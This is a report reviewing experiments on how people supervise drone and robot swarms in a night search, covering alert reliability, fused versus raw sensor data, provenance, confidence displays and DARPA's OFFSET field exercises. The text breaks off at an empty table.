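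Evidence is mixed on whether haste causes automation bias. Some studies find that people follow a machine's advice more often when they have less time, but Bahodi and colleagues also cite work by Cao and colleagues suggesting that people followed the advice more when they had more time. Giving the supervisor longer to decide may therefore not be enough to make them check the advice.

### False alarms and misses do different harm

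Researchers use "compliance" to mean acting when an alert sounds, and "reliance" to mean assuming that all is well when none does. One might expect false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance.

In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007), 32 students tracked a moving target while an automated aid monitored a set of gauges for them. Misses seemed to affect only reliance, but frequent false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and hurt overall performance more than frequent misses did.

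This doesn't mean that a search team should prefer misses. The students' false alarms and misses were about equally serious, but in a search a false alarm usually takes some seconds to check, while a miss may lead to the man's death. A false alarm can still be dangerous if it sends people to an icy quarry edge, so the best balance depends partly on what the team does with an alert.

The supervisor also learns more about the detector's false alarms than about its misses. A false alarm becomes obvious when someone opens the clip and sees a sheep, but a miss goes unnoticed unless someone finds the person another way. After an hour, the supervisor may know that the detector often raises false alarms but have no idea how often it misses people. The supervisor could then dismiss flags too readily and still trust a map that has turned green.

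### Alerts about robots in trouble

Most experiments on alerts for people supervising several robots concern problems with the robots themselves, such as a drone drifting off course. These alerts are easier to study than alerts about sightings because the software can determine whether they are true.

Bahodi and colleagues tested this kind of alert on 21 people, mainly students, who each supervised three or six simulated robots for two and a half minutes at a time. Every five seconds, a robot began to drift from its planned route. Six seconds later it either corrected itself or stopped. In half the trials an orange warning icon appeared beside the robot's name, and in the other half participants had to notice the drift on the map.

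With six robots, the warnings cut the median number of stopped robots from two to zero, and people corrected drifting robots about two seconds sooner. With three robots, people corrected them about one second sooner, and the number of stopped robots did not change significantly. So the warnings helped most when people had too much to watch, as a swarm supervisor would.

However, every orange icon correctly indicated that the robot had left its route. The experiment shows that accurate warnings help people notice problems, but it provides little evidence about what happens after an hour in which most warnings have been wrong.

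Another kind of alert warns of a problem's consequences. *An Alert-Generation Framework for Improving Resiliency in Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams* (2019) gives the example of a supervisor who doesn't foresee how one robot's failure will affect the mission. A warning prompts the supervisor to reassign the other robots in time. In *Assessing the Impact of Alerts on the Human Supervisor's Decision-Making Performance* (2024), Al-Hussaini, Guan and colleagues tested a similar system that simulated how a mission might unfold, warned of risks and suggested new tasks for the robots.

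Supervisors made better and faster decisions with the alerts, needed little training and achieved more in their missions. People who trusted automation more performed better when they had alerts. But trust helps only when the alerts are reliable. The students who followed wrong recommendations in the flight simulation might also have done well with an aid that was always right.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) studied the timing of alerts. Twenty people, mostly novices, supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors in three ten-minute sessions. They also checked a steady stream of objects the robot had detected. In one session the robot sent no alerts. In another it followed fixed rules, such as asking for help if it had moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds. In the third it used software trained on simulated missions to ask for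 help when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and a person's help was likely to work.

| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and then progress | None | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Workload (out of 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust rating | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

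The workload figures show that alerts can save effort. People found the session without alerts the most demanding because they had to keep looking at the robot to see whether it was stuck. Several said alerts were most useful while they were busy checking objects. The differences in trust were not significant, but Jiang and colleagues suggest that fixed rules may feel more trustworthy because people can see what triggers an alert.

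This approach would be harder to apply to sightings. When a stuck robot starts moving again after an alert, it is immediately clear that the alert was worthwhile, so software can learn from thousands of examples. A search for a missing person provides perhaps one success to learn from, at the end. The measures also leave out the times when a robot needed help but sent no alert, and those cases matter most in a search.

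Interruptions may do less harm than people expect. In *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*, Dahiya, Cai and colleagues (2023) interrupted 39 people who were monitoring several robots, either with a robot fault to correct or with an unrelated message. The interruptions did not significantly change their performance. A study of this size could miss a small effect, but the result is a reason not to blame every mistake on the number of alerts.

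Pilots want alerts that are hard to miss. In *Seeing, Hearing, Feeling*, Knieriemen, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) collected 154 critical situations from 55 drone pilots, most often collisions, pilot errors and lost signals. They then asked eight pilots to design alerts for four such situations, using a paper mock-up of a display for nine drones. All 32 designs combined visual and audible signals, and 22 added vibration. Every pilot wanted stronger signals for more serious problems.

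The pilots imagined one real emergency at a time. A beep, a spoken message and a buzz on the wrist may be ideal when a drone is about to hit a tree, but they would be too much every 6.5 seconds, especially for firefighters, who already complain about excessive audio. The experiment recorded preferences and did not test whether the designs worked.

### Alerts about possible sightings

The night search depends on looking at detections and deciding which ones matter. Two Danish student projects tested this task with eight participants each, so their results are only suggestive.

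In one study, participants from the national emergency agency, a drone company and a network of professional pilots handled alerts from five simulated drones, which they did not have to fly. Each alert opened a photograph with a red box around an object, and the participant chose either to have colleagues inspect the place or to ignore the alert. Alerts arrived at six or 14 a minute. In half the sessions, the screen also explained each alert by giving the object's type and colours and the software's confidence.

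Participants spent an average of 4.3 seconds on each alert when alerts were infrequent and 3.2 seconds when they were frequent, much less than 20 seconds. At that speed, one person could get through all 1,116 alerts in the 1% example in little more than an hour. But participants ignored 48% of the alerts that the researchers judged to need inspection.

Going faster did not significantly increase the errors, so time pressure may not explain them. The instructions stressed that each inspection would take colleagues away from other work, which may have made people reluctant to ask for one. The researchers also decided the correct answers themselves from the photographs, and some of the objects in them might have turned out to be rubbish in a real search.

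Explanations did not make people significantly faster or more accurate. People wrongly ignored more of the important alerts with explanations, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. All eight participants still preferred having explanations. Some relied heavily on the confidence score, which they may have misread. A score of 97% meant that the software was confident about the type of object, such as clothing, but did not show how likely the object was to belong to the missing person.

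The other project let people review detections at their own pace. Participants had five minutes to go through 62 stored pictures and find the six that showed a missing person or their belongings. They could filter the pictures by time and type of object. With the filters on the same page as the pictures, they found an average of 3.4 of the six and wrongly marked five others. With the filters on a separate page, they found 4.75 and wrongly marked one.

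Each layout came with a different missing person, so one search may have been easier. People who used the filters more did not clearly find more. Even in the better case, only three of the eight found all six pictures, and the list was far shorter than a real swarm might produce in two hours.

Barr and colleagues tested a more ambitious aid, an advising agent, which is software that recommends what to do next. Participants searched a simulated town for 20 minutes with six drones, both with and without the agent. The agent estimated the long-term benefit of possible actions, such as checking a particular alert, rescuing a stuck drone or changing a detection threshold. It showed the three it rated highest, which the participant could accept or ignore.

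With the agent, people found 20% more targets and searched 26.2% more of the area, with no significant difference in workload. They changed the search settings 6.75 times on average, mostly because the agent suggested it, compared with 2.25 times without the agent. So some of the benefit may have come from prompting people to use controls they would otherwise have used less.

The result for targets is weaker than its p-value of 0.04 suggests, because Barr and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement. A test that also allowed for the agent making things worse would give about 0.08. The result for area is much firmer. Most participants worked in technology or studied computer science. The researchers paid participants 15 cents for each target they identified, so they had good reason to attend to the drones' alerts.

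In an earlier trial of the system, the agent was meant to help operators deal with the many drone alerts, but its messages appeared in a separate tab. Operators felt pressed to answer the drones and often missed important messages from the agent. Barr and colleagues then put the messages and alerts in one list, in different colours.

### What each remedy hides

A service can try to cut false alarms by combining several sensors, but someone still has to divide their attention among the remaining detections. Every way of reducing that demand withholds some information from the supervisor. None of these experiments tested the suggestions in the last column of the table.

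| Remedy | What the supervisor may not see | How a service could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | Faint or partly hidden people | Store the weaker detections and map where they cluster |
| Ranking | Alerts too low on the list to reach in time | Show how many are unread, and where |
| Grouping | Differences between the detections in a group | Let the supervisor open each one |
| Explanation | Details in the picture that the words leave out | Show the picture first and the words afterwards |
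| Holding alerts back in busy periods | What the software withheld, and when | Keep a visible list of withheld alerts |
| Dedicated checker | The checker's doubts and the alerts they dismissed | Pass on the doubts, and have someone recheck a sample |

Raising the threshold is the simplest remedy, but it can look safer than it is because the detector's misses are not independent. A man curled up under a fir tree will score poorly on every pass, so even if the detector has eight chances to detect him, a higher threshold might make it miss him every time.

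The drones in Barr's simulation used two thresholds to reduce this problem. A drone stopped and waited for a human decision when a detection scored above the higher threshold. If the score fell between the two, the drone took a closer look and sent an alert that would expire. It dismissed the detection itself if the closer look didn't raise the score enough. This saves a lot of checking, but a person whose score stayed between the thresholds could disappear from the list before an operator had looked.

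Ranking keeps every alert on the list, but in practice it works as a threshold that moves with the supervisor's workload. A supervisor who does nothing else for two hours can check 360 alerts at 20 seconds each. In the 1% example, this leaves 756 unopened. A long radio call leaves even more unopened, although no one has decided that those alerts don't matter.

Grouping alerts is the best first step against repeated alerts, provided that a single dismissal doesn't cover too much. If a man is lying near some sheep, the software may put all the warm shapes under one marker. A supervisor who opens one picture, sees a sheep and dismisses the group would then dismiss the man too.

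Holding back less important alerts during busy periods is riskier. Ley and Carnaroli (2026), in the trade-press article *Building Safer Drone Operations*, describe new control stations that do this. It makes sense for a reminder about a routine battery change, but not for a possible sighting, because the busy period may have begun when several drones reached the place where the man is.

Using a dedicated checker hides the least from the team as a whole, since a person still looks at each alert, but it also takes the most staff time. At the 0.1% rate, checking would take 40% of one person's time. At 1%, it would take four people, each busy about 78% of the time, or five to keep each person busy no more than 70% of the time. The supervisor would see only what the checkers passed on, so "possible casualty" would reach the commander after two people had summarised it instead of one.

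The service would also need to know whether the checkers still notice a person after an hour of looking at sheep. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that their screeners examine. A fire service could insert recorded clips of a volunteer lying under trees, and mark each one as a test as soon as the checker had answered. One clip every ten minutes would add only 12 alerts to the search. If a checker dismissed two test clips in a row, someone else could take over and recheck the flags from the wood.

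## Laboratory evidence on fused and raw data

A checker looks at thermal clips, but the incident commander usually looks at a map that software has computed from them. The clips are raw data, the camera's output almost as recorded. The map is fused data, which combines the output of several sensors or machines into one picture. Nobody can watch 24 video feeds at once, so a commander who uses a swarm needs some fusion. But fusion drops details, some of which might have changed the commander's decision.

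### From camera to map

Suppose drone 17 flies over the east edge of the quarry at 22:37, drone 9 follows two minutes later, and both thermal cameras detect something warm under a tree. The two reports go through about five steps before they reach the command vehicle.

| Step | What the software does | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Draws a box around each warm shape and scores how much it looks like a person | Shapes that score too low, and everything outside the box |
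| Matching | Decides whether two boxes show the same object | The chance that it decided wrongly |
| Combining | Works out one estimate from the matched reports | Which camera reported what, and where they disagreed |
| Scoring | Turns the estimate into a priority and compares it with a threshold | The reasons for the number |
| Display | Draws a marker or colours a square | Small differences in score, and often the age of the reports |

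The settings that determine how much the software drops at the first step may vary across the map. In Barr and colleagues' simulated search, the operator could choose a different height, speed and pair of detection thresholds for each area, because a forest is harder to search than a desert. With settings like these, a faint shape might produce an alert over the pasture but not over the wood. If neither place produced an alert, both would look equally empty on the commander's map.

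Matching depends on the accuracy of each drone's position estimate. If the estimates can be five metres out, the software might treat any two reports within ten metres of each other as one object. It would then merge a man with the rock he is sheltering behind. With a shorter matching distance, it might draw two markers for one man, and the commander might send two teams.

Combining scores can make a disagreement look like mild agreement. If one camera gives a shape 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, the same as if both had given it 0.5. Somebody ought to look at the conflicting scores straight away, because one of the cameras is badly wrong.

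### Two cameras and one warm rock

The most important information lost when reports are combined is why two of them agree. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the man is under the tree. Each camera signals 90% of the time if he is there and 10% of the time if he isn't, so a signal is nine times as likely if he is there.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 spots like this one, ten have a missing person. The first camera signals at nine of those ten and at 99 of the other 990, so only nine of its 108 signals are right, or about 8%. A second camera then checks those 108 spots. If its mistakes are independent of the first camera's, it signals again at about eight of the nine spots with a person but at only ten of the 99 without one. The chance that a spot with two signals has a person rises to 45%.

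Software usually does this by multiplying odds. A 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99, and each signal multiplies the odds by nine:

(1/99) × 9 × 9 = 81/99, and 81 / (81 + 99) = 45%.

But suppose all 99 false signals came from rocks that still held the afternoon's heat. The second camera also responds to heat, so it signals again at all 99, as well as at the nine spots with a person. The chance that a signal marks a person is still about 8%, so the second report should not have changed the odds.

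The error grows with more drones. If the software treats a third camera's signal as independent too, it calculates 88%, and with a fourth it reaches 98.5%, though the rock is the same and the right answer is still 8%. Drones in a swarm often carry the same camera and run the same classifier, so they are likely to share weaknesses. But a second drone sees the rock from a slightly different angle, so the right answer will often lie between 8% and the software's figure. If the second drone's signal should multiply the odds by three, the answer would be 21%.

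Drone passes that find no one can also share an error, because a thick branch that hides the man from one drone may hide him from the next two.

This weakens the case for having a second drone confirm a sighting before anyone goes near the quarry edge. Another thermal camera on the same flight path might add almost nothing. The second drone could instead use a spotlight and an ordinary camera, or a loudspeaker to ask the man to wave. These methods can fail too, but a warm rock is less likely to cause a false confirmation.

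### What provenance adds

A marker that reads "45%" looks the same whether the second report added a lot of evidence or none. Provenance, the record of which sensors and processing steps produced the marker, lets someone tell the difference. In each row below, the software started from 1% and multiplied the odds by nine twice.

| What the map shows | Provenance | What could explain both reports | Better estimate |
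|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | A thermal camera, and a microphone that picked up a voice | Little except a person | About 45% |
| 45% | Two thermal cameras running the same classifier | A warm rock | About 8% if the rock would set off both |
| 45% | One thermal report that arrived through two neighbouring drones | It is the same report | About 8% |

Counting the same report twice (third row) is a particular risk in swarms, because drones pass information to their neighbours. Unless each report carries an identifier, the software may count it again when it arrives by another route.

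Provenance also lets people withdraw evidence. If the pilot discovers at 22:50 that ice has formed on drone 9's lens, the software can find and recalculate every estimate that used drone 9. A service that stored only the final scores would have to keep or discard them all.

To correct the number, a supervisor who sees "two thermal cameras" in the record still has to know that thermal cameras tend to make the same mistakes, and have time to think about it. The software could instead apply a cautious rule, such as counting all thermal reports of one spot as a single report. That would keep the rock at 8%, but also a real man whom four drones had seen from four sides.

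### What people understood and what they preferred

Most experiments on swarm displays compare showing every machine with showing a summary of the group, which is related to the choice between raw and fused data. Some measure what people know about the swarm, and others measure which display people like. Wattearachchi and colleagues recommend designing displays to improve tested awareness, which was associated with better performance in their tablet experiment.

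The largest of these studies measured only opinions. Divband Soorati, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a User-Centered Interaction Interface for Human–Swarm Teaming*, showed 100 people a 35-second video of 50 simulated drones as black dots, then a video of a heat map. People rated the heat map as more usable and more acceptable. When asked which display they would want in various situations, 79 chose the heat map for a larger swarm and 72 chose it for time-critical situations, but 74 preferred to see individual drones for detecting errors in the swarm.

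Divband Soorati and colleagues conclude that heat maps are more effective, which is a stronger claim than these results support. Participants did not have to perform a task with the displays or answer questions about what the swarm was doing. They also all appear to have seen the dots first, so some of the heat map's advantage could come from seeing the swarm a second time. The map showed how densely the drones were packed, which does not indicate where a missing person might be.

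Preferring to see individual drones when looking for errors makes sense, because one drone with a frozen camera barely changes a map built from fifty drones' data. But the evidence for this preference is weaker than it looks. Hunt and colleagues write that operators often still need to see individual machines to diagnose faults, and they cite the same 100-person study, whose participants only imagined faults and didn't have to find any. Wattearachchi and colleagues offer some separate support. While designing their interface, they identified six groups of information that its supervisors would need, and two concerned robots that had broken down or become trapped. They didn't compare the interface with another display, though.

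*Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) tested participants' understanding directly. Each participant supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones. Each group had to find the best of several nearby sites and move there, then do it again. The participant could tell a group to investigate a site, abandon it or settle on it. One display drew all 800 drones, coloured by what they were doing. The other showed each group as a four-part icon, and each part grew brighter as more drones entered the state it represented. About once a minute, the researchers asked a question such as which groups were investigating site 3.

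| | Every drone on the map | One icon per group |
|---|---|---|
| Perception questions answered correctly | 59% | 92% |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 72% | 88% |
| Projection questions answered correctly | 65% | 90% |
| Self-rated awareness (maximum 13) | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| Average value of the sites chosen (maximum 100) | 90.3 | 92.1 |
| How often people abandoned the best site | 32% | 44% |

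The differences in awareness were statistically significant, but those in the last two rows were not. People knew much more about the swarm when they had the icons, but there is no clear sign that they chose better sites. Roundtree and colleagues suggest that the icons may not have made a site's value stand out enough.

The 28 people who saw every drone and the 28 who saw icons came from different universities and took part in separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments may explain part of the result. But the gap in awareness is large, and the icon group didn't have significantly more gaming experience or better spatial reasoning.

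A summary can also preserve what people need to predict a swarm's movements. In *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States* (Walker, Lewis and Sycara, 2016), people predicted what a swarm would do next as well from its average position and an ellipse around it as from full information. They did worse when the display showed only a few "leader" robots. A good summary may therefore be safer for a supervisor than a small sample of the raw detail, at least for following where the swarm is going.

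The best display depends on the task and on the swarm's algorithm. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* cites an experiment in which abstract displays did worse than individual ones when people had to steer a swarm past obstacles. Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) tested two displays with two algorithms in a follow-up, *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, and found that no single combination was best. They also describe an earlier experiment in which people did best by leaving a swarm mostly alone when its information was reliable and intervening a lot when it was wrong or incomplete. A supervisor can do this only if they can tell whether the swarm's information is reliable.

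### Two tests with professional pilots

In *Fostering Trust Through User Interface Design in Multi-Drone Search and Rescue*, Ahlskog, Bahodi and colleagues (2024) studied people whose work was much closer to the night search. Ten Swedish professionals, from organisations including the police and the sea rescue society, each supervised two simulated searches of about ten minutes. In one, the map included a heat map with darker colours where the lost person was more likely to be.

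The prediction of the missing person's location was based on past cases and the place where someone last saw the person. It contained no information from the drones' cameras, so the experiment doesn't compare fused with raw sensor data. The drones' flight path didn't depend on the prediction either, because they flew back and forth in a fixed pattern. One pilot said he would rather have started the search at the most likely spot.

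Ahlskog and colleagues report that the heat map increased trust and reduced workload. They base the trust claim on one of twelve questionnaire items. With twelve separate tests, there is nearly an even chance that at least one will look significant by luck. Workload was slightly lower with the heat map, but they report no significance test for the difference.

The pilots correctly answered 54% of the questions about the situation. Ahlskog and colleagues don't compare the two displays on this measure, so it is unclear whether the heat map helped. When asked how many active drones were flying over the heat map, pilots answered correctly only 20% of the time. They liked the heat map, but also wanted to stop a drone at a possible sighting and take a closer look themselves.

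Measured awareness and acceptance diverged more clearly in *FleetScape*, the mixed-reality table. Six experienced pilots wore headsets and supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, in runs of up to seven minutes. The table showed miniature buildings with the drones above them, and the scanned surfaces filled in as the drones worked.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
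| Awareness of the mission's progress (maximum 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of the drones' condition (maximum 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Self-rated awareness (maximum 13) | 7.7 | 6.1 | 4.8 |

As the fleet grew, pilots kept most of their understanding of the mission but lost track of which drones were in trouble and why. This is roughly what we would expect if a shared picture helps more with the overall view than with finding faults. However, the study had only six pilots and did not compare the system with an ordinary screen, and the pattern could easily change in a larger study. The pilots still rated their intention to use the system at 6 out of 7, so a fire service that asked only whether its supervisors liked the display would have missed the fall in awareness.

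These display studies show that a summary can help people follow a large swarm, but they don't show whether people notice when the summary is wrong about what is on the ground. None of them gave one group camera feeds and another group a map computed from the same feeds.

### How much explanation helps

Explanations might restore some of the information that fusion drops. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied how much explanation people can use when several drones change their behaviour on their own. In an early version, 26 students watched recordings of drones explaining their actions in detail, and 83% could not understand or check everything that happened at the same time.

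The researchers then shortened the explanations. A few words beside each drone gave the event and its response, such as flying lower and slower because of mist. A larger box with more detail and some frames of video opened only when the drone's confidence was low. For the main test, they analysed answers from 78 online workers, who each watched one of five 90-second videos, and seven people with drone experience, who watched all five.

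When two drones acted at once, 64% of the workers understood both events with brief explanations, compared with 48% with detailed ones. The figures come from different videos, each watched by an average of only 16 workers, so the gap may be due to chance or to the videos themselves. However, the students' difficulties also suggest that brief explanations are easier to follow, and the workers' most common complaint was "things happening too fast".

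Showing the details only when a drone's confidence is low saves attention, but it fails when a drone reports an error with high confidence. In one video, a drone reported mist that wasn't there. Its confidence was high, so the screen showed only the brief explanation. Two of the seven experts noticed the mistake.

In another video, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to follow it, and five of the experts accepted the detection. The workers got 23% of the mission's details right in that video, compared with 62.5% in one where the drone was correct. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. But their screens always included an explanation, so the study can't show how people would have judged the same mistakes without one. It does show that an explanation is not enough to expose a false detection, probably because an explanation such as "Following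 a person" repeats the drone's error.

### Showing what the swarm doesn't know

A display can also show how uncertain each part of the picture is. Suppose two squares on the map each have a 1% chance of containing the man. No drone has flown over the first. The second started at 3.3% and fell to 1% after one drone searched it and found nothing. The supervisor might send a drone to the first and a person on foot to the second, but a map of probabilities shows both in the same colour.

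Divband Soorati and colleagues designed an interface that shows a simulated drone swarm's observations separately from its confidence in them. Each drone keeps a belief map of what it has observed in each square and a confidence map of how certain that information is. Confidence rises when a drone visits a square and falls as the information ages. When two drones meet, they blend their maps, and the operator sees the result as two heat maps.

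The operator also steers the swarm by editing the confidence map, since the drones fly towards areas of low confidence and avoid areas of high confidence. To keep them away from power cables, for example, the operator raises the confidence there. The map then shows high confidence about ground that no drone has looked at. A commander who saw a copy of the map, or a colleague who took over from the operator, could easily think that drones had searched it. Putting commands and evidence on separate layers, or recording where each value came from, would prevent this.

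FleetScape shows confidence differently, colouring each scanned point by how reliable it is. Some pilots used the points to judge how well the drones had covered a surface. One switched them off because they cluttered the view, and another confused them with the drones' planned stops. All six pilots had the same colours, so the study can't show whether the colours improved their decisions.

A useful test would give supervisors the same search with and without the uncertainty displayed, and count how often they sent people to the wrong place or left the right place unsearched. It would also have to check that supervisors understood the display, because people can easily misread a confidence score, as participants in the Danish study of alerts may have done.

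### Summaries in words

A language model could add a sixth step by summarizing the map, the alerts and perhaps the video in a few sentences. The commander might read, "Two drones have confirmed a likely casualty at the east lip." This is quick to read and easy to pass on by radio. But "confirmed" implies that the two cameras are independent, and a commander who reads it is even less likely to suspect a rock than one who sees a score of 45%.

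Experiments with language models and drones have tended to test other uses. *Chat with UAV* (2025) tested a system that turns ordinary language into drone commands. Sixty people with experience of drones or robots watched clips of drones carrying out tasks and said which control method they preferred. They liked the language-model system, although its delays made it less appealing for long, complicated tasks. Barr and colleagues note that the developers of an earlier system, which let operators talk to a team of drones, did no human studies and did not test whether it could produce timely comments.

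Neither result shows whether a supervisor would notice that a summary had left out a doubt. Researchers could test this by writing some summaries from reports that share an error and others from independent reports, and checking whether people treat them differently. They could then add a clause about the reports' source, such as "both reports come from thermal cameras", and see whether it helps.

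### Raw data on demand

The main argument for giving commanders fused data is that their attention is limited. A commander with forty people on foot can't study thermal clips, and people in Roundtree's experiment knew more when they saw less detail. A summary also needs less radio capacity than video, which may not arrive at all. At the Grenfell Tower fire, for example, commanders could not see the police helicopter's pictures.

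The case for raw data is that fusion keeps only what its designers expected to matter. A detector trained to find people will not detect ice on the upper path or an open gate. Experienced commanders also recognise situations from small cues, as the fire officers in Klein's interviews did. A commander might see from the clip that the pale blur has a sharp, straight edge and is probably a rock, but a score would not show that edge.

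Many designs offer both fused and raw data. Barr and colleagues put a map in the middle of the screen and a row of small camera views above it, any of which the operator could enlarge. This works only if operators look at the raw data when it matters, and there are two pieces of evidence that they often don't.

In Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's videos, the feeds were already on the screen. When one drone reported an event, just over 80% of the workers looked at its feed or said they wanted to. When two drones reported events at once, most looked at one feed or the other, and only about 20% looked at both. In Roundtree's experiment, people could open a window showing how much support a site had before abandoning it. The window was open for an average of 24% of abandoned sites with the individual display and 34% with the icons. The medians were only 10.5% and 15%, so a few people checked often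 and most hardly ever did. (The window held more detailed figures, not camera pictures, so this is indirect evidence about raw data.)

Checking the feed doesn't guarantee understanding, either. The video with the false person was one of those in which more than 80% of workers checked the feed or wanted to, and they still misunderstood most of what had happened. Ten people complained of trouble recognising objects in it.

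Time pressure probably makes both problems worse, but it may affect some displays more than others. Coury and Boulette (1992) trained 20 people to judge the state of a system, either from separate digits or from a polygon that combined several readings into one shape. Participants then had all, half or a quarter of the time they had taken at their own pace. Their performance under time pressure depended on the type of display and on how uncertain the readings were. Researchers could test swarm supervisors in the same way by giving them a quarter of their normal time, including a few warm rocks, and recording who opened the clip and whether it changed their decision.

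People seem more willing to use raw data when they know what is wrong with the fused picture. FleetScape made the drones' positions on the table drift whenever the satellite signal failed, and alerted the pilots to the failure. The pilots used the table for a rough position and the camera for precise flying. A supervisor looking at "45%" is not warned that two cameras may have seen the same rock, but software that records provenance could give that warning.

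The picture could also appear without a request. In the interface that *Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming* (2023) describes, a simulated camera view opens as a drone approaches a possible casualty and sharpens as the drone gets closer. The user can decide early whether the view shows a casualty, which may save the drone a journey. A fire service could do the same for the few reports where responding would put people in danger. Before the commander sent eight people to the quarry edge, the clip, the score and the names of the sensors would appear together in the command vehicle.

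That would take perhaps twenty seconds, but it might occupy more of the commander's attention than the service intended. Firefighters in an earlier study by Agrawal's team said that once they detected a victim, they wanted to focus entirely on that person. A commander who has seen a pale shape under a tree may find it hard to go back to the map, even if the shape is probably a rock and the pasture is still unsearched.

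## Military field exercises with swarms of more than a hundred robots

Most people in these laboratory experiments supervised simulated drones, often for only a few minutes. The main evidence that one person can direct a very large swarm outdoors comes from OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, began in 2017. DARPA wanted to let small infantry units send up to 250 small air and ground robots into a few city blocks. Much of the robots' work was scouting. The U.S. Army's *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* quotes an estimate that scouting the last test site on foot would take at least a company of soldiers, usually a hundred or more.

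Two teams of contractors each built a swarm and tested it in mock towns on military bases. Raytheon BBN led one team, which included Oregon State University and the company SIFT, and Northrop Grumman led the other. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) counts six exercises, but *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) reports that the fifth never took place. The Raytheon team used up to 55 drones and 30 ground robots at the third exercise, and had 139 drones and 44 ground robots by the last. The robots cost between $750 and $3,900 each.

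The final exercise took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, Tennessee, in a mock town of 43 buildings on about ten hectares. The robots searched for printed markers, similar to QR codes, that stood for civilians, enemies, bombs and clues. Some markers had radio beacons that could disable a robot until a "medic" revived it.

### Plans, plays and a virtual town

Before each mission, the Raytheon team wrote a plan, which it could test in a simulator. The plan divided the work into phases, such as surveying the buildings and then acting on what the robots had found. During the mission, the supervisor, whom the team called the swarm commander, started each phase by pressing a virtual button and did not steer the robots.

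For anything the plan didn't cover, the supervisor chose a "play", a ready-made group behaviour with adjustable settings. In an interview with Oregon State University, Julie Adams, who led the study of the supervisors, compares this to a quarterback choosing a play and adapting it to the weather and the other team. In one play, five drones surveyed a building, four looking at the walls and one at the roof. The supervisor could point at a building, and the software would choose the nearest suitable robots. Each robot then planned its own route.

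The supervisor worked indoors, out of sight of the robots, and wore a virtual-reality headset that displayed the town as a three-dimensional model. An icon for each robot showed its battery level, its current task and whether it was still in contact. Robots carrying out the same play shared a colour. The display hid less important markers, and a synthetic voice announced when a play had failed.

This was almost entirely fused data. The team had tried live video at earlier exercises and found it not very useful outdoors, because the pictures were poor, the network could carry few of them, and the robots kept losing contact. Indoors, the robots were completely out of contact.

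Drones could also hand over tasks without the supervisor's help. When a battery ran low, the software sent a replacement drone. If the task could be interrupted, the first drone flew home at once; otherwise it waited for the replacement to arrive. People still had to change the batteries, which allowed only 10 to 20 minutes of flight. In the night search, with 24 drones in the air for half an hour each, one would land about every 75 seconds.

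The single supervisor had help from other team members, who changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and ran the software that passed orders to the robots. A colleague told the supervisor which plans and plays to use, much as an incident commander might. The researcher measuring the supervisor's workload also relayed messages from the rest of the team.

### Measuring the supervisors' workload

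Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the Raytheon team's two supervisors over 12 shifts at the final exercise. They conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can supervise such a swarm.

About every ten minutes, a researcher asked the supervisor to rate their stress, their fatigue and five kinds of workload (thinking, looking, listening, speaking and physical effort) from 1 to 7. A chest strap recorded the supervisor's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured noise. Every five seconds, software combined these signals into an estimate of overall workload. A score of 60 or more counted as overload and 25 or less as underload.

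Of the 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3%) showed overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours, and none showed underload. The overload was spread unevenly across eight of the 12 shifts. On 16 November, when important visitors came to watch, the supervisor was overloaded for 16% of the first 35 minutes.

The estimates are less direct than their number suggests. The supervisors couldn't wear an eye tracker under the headset, so Adams and colleagues used a typical value for visual workload from an earlier model of a person supervising one aircraft. They did the same for speech when those recordings were missing. The final score was

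100 × (measured workload + assumed workload) / 70.4,

where 70.4 was the highest overall workload in that earlier model. Because the assumed part did not vary with what was on the display, the score could not rise when the supervisor had too much to look at. This is a serious gap in a job that Adams and colleagues expected to depend heavily on vision.

The noise meter also kept failing. Even in the five shifts when it worked part of the time, it produced only 22% of the expected readings, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values around the average. But stress seems to have raised the estimates of physical effort, so some of the recorded overload may have been nerves. These errors bias the results in different directions, so the 3% is a rough figure.

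### Which robots count

Reports of the exercise differ on the swarm's size. According to C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment*, one operator controlled 130 physical and 30 simulated drones with Raytheon's system. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* reports up to 250 vehicles at once, which must include simulated ones because the team had 183 physical robots.

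Simulated robots appeared on the supervisor's display and took commands just like real ones. They are reasonable for testing how many icons and tasks one person can handle, but they could not block one another or fall on people. The shift records in the study by Adams and colleagues list real and simulated robots separately. The table below covers eight of the 12 shifts, with the supervisors labelled A and B.

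| Shift | Supervisor | Physical robots | Simulated robots | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
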